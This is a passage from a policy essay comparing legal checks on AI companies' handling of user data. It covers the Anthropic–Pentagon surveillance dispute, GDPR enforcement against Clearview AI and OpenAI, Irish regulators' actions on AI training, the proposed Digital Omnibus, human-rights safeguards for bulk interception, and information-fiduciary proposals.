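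The House of Representatives passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. POGO points to two newer bills, Wyden's Government Surveillance Reform Act and the SAFE Act of Senators Dick Durbin and Mike Lee, which would each cover both purchased data and Section 702. Neither had passed by early December 2026.

The Biden administration opposed the 2024 bill because foreign governments and private companies could still buy data that American agencies could not. This is a good reason to restrict brokers' sales to everyone, but a poor one for letting the FBI buy without a warrant, since a foreign buyer cannot prosecute people in the United States. The bill's weakness is instead that agencies could still use AI to analyze data they had collected themselves, along with public posts and property records. The bill would reduce the data available for mass surveillance but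 would not limit how agencies analyze it, whereas Anthropic tried to limit the analysis through its contract.

### A company as a check on the state

Unlike the telegraph companies in Project SHAMROCK, Anthropic asked what the government might do with its help and refused to provide some of it. Anthropic lost business as a result, and its refusal started a public argument about government purchases of data that privacy groups had been trying to start for years. A contract can also set a limit within weeks, whereas Congress has been debating the data broker bills since 2021.

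The contract was a weak safeguard for citizens. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to it, and an American whose data an agency had analysed could not have enforced it. Anthropic's executives could have dropped the limits they set, as they had already dropped others for national security customers. They also had to decide what counted as "mass" surveillance, including whether ten thousand people would be enough. The limit on surveillance did not protect foreigners. The Pentagon had a replacement within hours, so one company's refusal restrains the government only if its rivals also refuse or its model is much better than theirs.

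Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues that such decisions do not belong to a company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Voters can remove a president but have no say over Amodei. Few people would want an arms manufacturer to choose the army's targets, and a company with better lawyers and worse values could use the same contractual power to block something the public supports.

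Thayer's argument is strong for military operations but weaker for domestic surveillance. Elections restrain a government only if voters know what it does, and agencies bought location data for years before the public found out. Congress is also part of the elected government, and one of its chambers has voted to ban many of these purchases. Still, his argument points to the right remedy, a law that binds every agency and every supplier. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU, who backed Anthropic's decision to speak out, made a similar point when he said that Congress "also must step up".

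Part of FIRE's case could make such laws harder to pass. The groups argue that the First Amendment protects Claude's design and safeguards from government interference because they are a form of expression. If courts accepted that broadly, AI companies could use the same argument against rules that require safety features or limit what their models may infer about people. Lin's main reasoning, that the government punished Anthropic for its public criticism, carries less of this risk.

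### The government's leverage over AI companies

The designation was one of several ways the government put pressure on AI companies in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that a licensing requirement now exists in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

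Government officials who can delay a model's release have considerable power over the company that built it. But this power concerns what the models can do, such as helping someone break into a computer network. It does not limit how many conversations OpenAI or Anthropic stores, which employees may search them or what the companies infer about their users.

The government's leverage could also make users' data less safe. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a reason to cooperate when an agency informally asks for information, or to leave a legal demand unchallenged. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in two courts, but it was defending its own business, and it might not fight as hard to keep an agency from getting a customer's chats.

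## European data protection law: the Clearview AI and OpenAI cases

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds almost every company that handles personal data about people in Europe, regardless of its contracts, whereas Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon bound only the two parties to it. The GDPR took effect in 2018, and Britain kept a near-copy after leaving the EU. Regulators have used it against Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, and against OpenAI. These cases show how far a general privacy law can replace the kind of oversight that intelligence agencies are subject to.

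### What the GDPR requires

A company needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The bases that matter most for chatbots are the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the company's "legitimate interests", which only count if the person's own interests and rights don't outweigh them. OpenAI can process a user's question under its contract with the user, because it has agreed to answer. It needs a separate basis to train its next model on that question, and AI companies usually claim a legitimate interest.

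Purpose limitation requires a company to say why it is collecting data and not to use the data later for anything incompatible with that purpose. No such rule stopped the NSA from searching its telegram tapes for Americans' names. Minimisation means collecting no more than the purpose requires. King and colleagues warn that AI developers have a strong incentive to undermine both principles, because they need ever more training text and their own customers produce it.

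The GDPR bans the use of especially sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sex life and biometric data that identifies someone, such as a faceprint, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice extended the protection to sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that made officials publish their partners' names, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. An AI company that infers a user's religion therefore can't defend itself by saying that the user never mentioned it. But almost any long chat history would support some such inference, and regulators have not worked out what a chatbot company should do about that.

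People can ask a company for a copy of their data, which it must normally provide within a month, and can have the data corrected or deleted in many circumstances. Germans gained a similar right over Stasi files through the Stasi Records Act, after the ministry had ceased to exist. The right of access works reasonably well for chatbots, and Dash and colleagues relied on it for their memory study. Deletion is harder because OpenAI can erase a stored conversation but can't easily remove what a model has learned from it.

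Each country's data protection authority enforces the law. It can order a company to stop and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company has its European headquarters in an EU country, that country's authority leads cross-border cases. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their European headquarters in Ireland.

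### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from public websites. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how it works. Software copies each photograph, along with other data from the page, and turns the face into a set of numbers. A police officer or security official uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and Clearview returns the most similar faces and the data attached to them. The tribunal put the database at tens of billions of images, and the Dutch data protection authority put it at more than 30 billion when it fined Clearview in 2024.

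Clearview is much more like an intelligence agency than OpenAI is. Clearview collects data on people who have never heard of it in order to identify them, and its customers can arrest them.

| Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
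| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, and there is no public record that Clearview has paid any of them. The company says it has no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply to it. It has no European bank account for a regulator to seize. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, which could at least make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

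Clearview did better in Britain at first, where it appealed against its fine and a tribunal overturned it in October 2023. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal reasoned that Clearview's work fell outside the law because it sold only to police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and to their contractors. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, adds that Clearview had no presence in the UK and no British police customers. On this view, the GDPR would have applied to a company that sold face searches to supermarkets, but not to one that sold the same searches to a foreign spy agency.

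The Upper Tribunal rejected this in October 2025. It held that the exemption covers activities that states have reserved for themselves, and that a private company does not gain it by serving a foreign state. It also held that a company can be involved in monitoring people's behaviour without any human watching them. Automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can be enough if someone might later use it to profile a person. The 1982 American defence rules that James Clapper's critics examined in 2013 defined collecting data in nearly the opposite way.

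The ruling matters less for OpenAI, which falls under the law anyway because it offers its service to Europeans, than for a foreign data broker or AI start-up that profiles Europeans for an intelligence agency without ever dealing with them. But the tribunal decided only that the regulator had jurisdiction, and sent the question of the fine back to the lower tribunal. According to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), a statement from the British data protection authority (ICO), Clearview received permission in December 2025, more than three years after the fine, to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal.

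### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case after seeing press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. ChatGPT returned about four weeks later. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI had agreed to make its privacy policy easier to find and to give EU citizens a form to opt out of having their data used for training.

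In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had begun training without first identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about what it did with their data, had not reported the bug to the Garante, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

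The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on the one-stop-shop rule. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European headquarters on 15 February 2024, after the Garante opened its formal proceedings but nine months before the Garante imposed the fine. Colla held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland at that point. The Garante had sent Ireland the breaches it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished, but Colla found no legal basis for dividing them.

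*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that this creates a gap in enforcement, because the breaches took place before OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland and it is doubtful that the Irish authority can punish them either. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which could make all their cases collapse by opening an EU headquarters shortly before the first fine.

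The judge's view had some support. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, pending cases should move to the new lead authority, and other countries had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. A single authority also prevents contradictory orders to a company. But the critics are right about the incentive, because a company should not be able to choose its regulator after breaking the rules. The Court of Justice could settle the matter if a national court referred the question to it.

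The annulled fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of a generative AI service, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which nevertheless describes the Garante's findings as difficult to dispute. The threat of losing a national market achieved more than the fine did. The article says the temporary ban led OpenAI within weeks to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

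### Pressure behind closed doors

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has also got companies to change their practices without fining them. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the DPC went to court to stop X from using public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently.

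The newest example concerns AI agents that connect to a user's email and private messages. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) said in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on data their agents took from private messages, but had promised not to. The DPC called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users". It was especially concerned about people who write to someone without knowing that the recipient's AI agent will read the message. Their situation resembles that of Americans whose messages the NSA collects incidentally, though the NSA's purpose is to spy.

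This intervention is the most useful thing European regulators have done about chatbots, because it came before the companies had collected the data, whereas intelligence oversight often comes years later. But the DPC did not name the companies or publish their promises, so outsiders can't tell whether a company breaks them. The DPC says it will check, and may take further action.

Regulators also have trouble collecting fines. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%. An Irish court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal. A new EU regulation should speed up investigations, but it doesn't address delays in court. According to PwC's *Council adopts regulation to speed up cross-border data protection complaints* (2025), authorities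 will normally have to finish cross-border cases within 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex. These deadlines apply from spring 2027.

ChatGPT is also subject to the EU's Digital Services Act. In August 2026 the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Act because it has 159 million monthly users (Kitson, 2026, *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act*). The Act requires such services to assess the risks they pose to fundamental rights, including privacy, and to pay for an independent audit every year. These duties start four months after the designation. The audit may become OpenAI's closest equivalent to an intelligence agency's inspector general, though it will check compliance with the Act and not necessarily which employees have opened which chats.

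### A proposed exception for AI

The EU may loosen the GDPR before regulators have thoroughly tested it on chatbots. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws. The member states agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new Article 88bis would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest, without asking for consent. Companies already rely on legitimate interest for this, but its legality is disputed, and the article would settle much of the dispute in their favour.

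noyb's *AI* (2026), a campaign statement, calls the change a "digital expropriation" and says it would make almost any use of personal data for AI lawful automatically. This seems exaggerated. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the existing article on legitimate interests would remain the legal basis, and people could still object. That article requires companies to weigh their interests against people's rights. But noyb has good reason to worry about people who have never used a chatbot. Someone whose old messages end up in a training set can't object to something they don't know about. The article would also cover operating AI as well as training it, so companies might rely on it when they build memories and profiles from chats.

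The member states rejected another Commission proposal, which could have done more damage. The Commission had wanted to exclude some data that does not directly name anyone from the GDPR's definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the existing definition. The experiments by Lermen and colleagues suggest that a language model can put names back on a good deal of such data. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the member states.

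### Spies and the human rights court

The GDPR hardly applies to intelligence agencies. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so a French or German agency's own files fall outside the regulation. EU law does apply when a government makes phone or internet companies hand over data in bulk, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2020 in a case brought by Privacy International.

The agencies answer instead to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU and also covers Britain. In Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom, campaigners and journalists challenged the mass interception of internet traffic that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. In May 2021 the court's Grand Chamber accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards" from collection to deletion. It found three main faults in the British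 system. A government minister, rather than an independent body, had approved the interception. The warrant applications had not described the categories of search terms. Analysts had not needed internal approval before searching for a particular person.

The court now examines whether a country's law sets rules on eight matters. Human rights law binds states, not companies, so the comparison below is only an analogy.

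| What the law must settle | Nearest equivalent at a chatbot company |
|---|---|
| The grounds for interception | Privacy policies list purposes, often in broad terms |
| Whose communications may be intercepted | Ordinary accounts by default; private modes and some business contracts limit storage |
| Who authorises it | The company's own staff; no outside body approves searches |
| How analysts select, examine and use the material | Some companies describe their review process, but not their search terms |
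| Precautions when sharing it | Published rules for police demands, with less detail on voluntary referrals |
| Time limits and deletion | From no storage at all to indefinite storage |
| Independent supervision | Data protection authorities in Europe; no dedicated supervisor in the United States |
| Independent review afterwards | Regulators and courts, if the user finds out what happened |

No major chatbot company clearly meets all eight. They do fairly well at publishing general rules and worst at independent authorisation, which the GDPR does not require. European regulators can inspect a company's records and order it to stop, but nobody outside OpenAI has to approve what it searches its users' chats for.

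Demanding all these safeguards for ordinary storage would be excessive, because people choose to use a chatbot and usually want it to keep their conversations. The safeguards are much easier to justify when a company searches for people to report to the police or name in a threat report. A judge could not approve every automated scan, but an independent body could approve the categories a company looks for, such as planned violence or state propaganda. A company could also require a manager's recorded approval before an employee looks up a named user. This would take little effort, and some companies may already do it.

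People have fewer rights over the files intelligence agencies keep on them than the GDPR gives them over their ChatGPT data. A British resident can ask OpenAI for a copy of their chats. They can also complain about British intelligence to a special tribunal without having to prove that anyone spied on them, but if they lose, the tribunal will usually not say whether an agency holds anything on them.

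### The American gap and information fiduciaries

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but California and 19 other states have passed consumer privacy laws, according to King and colleagues. California's, which they consider the broadest, lets people see, correct and delete their data, but does not prohibit companies from collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. By 2025 it had made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they trained on it, but it had not acted against any large chatbot developer over privacy.

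An Illinois law did the most to restrain Clearview. It requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints, and lets people sue if they don't. In 2022 Clearview settled one lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave the people affected a 23% stake in Clearview, worth roughly $50 million. The Illinois law is much narrower than European data protection law, but it worked better because people could enforce it in Clearview's home country, where European regulators could not enforce theirs.

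Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different approach in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He compared online companies to doctors and lawyers, who are fiduciaries. The law requires them to act in their clients' interests because clients have to trust them with private information. Balkin argued that companies that invite the same trust should have similar, though narrower, duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still make money from data, but not by using it against the people who provided it. He also thought these duties would survive a First Amendment challenge, since courts already allow the government to restrict what a doctor reveals about a patient.

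Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors of American companies already owe a duty to shareholders, and that a company can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if it earns its money by tracking users and holding their attention for advertisers. Doctors may be tempted to order unnecessary tests, but their whole business doesn't depend on their patients' weaknesses. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make large companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or banning harmful business models.

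Balkin answered that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. He is right about the legal conflict, but Khan and Pozen are right that a company would keep looking for ways around a duty that threatened its main income. Their objection fits Facebook better than a chatbot that people pay for. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other people's interests against profit, although only shareholders can sue to enforce this. The objection becomes stronger as OpenAI sells more advertising in ChatGPT.

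A chatbot that gives advice about a divorce or a diagnosis is more like the doctor in Balkin's analogy than a social network is. It would be reasonable for AI companies to accept a fiduciary duty in exchange for the legal privilege that Sam Altman wants for chats. Without the privilege, even a company loyal to its users would have to hand over their chats when it received a valid warrant.
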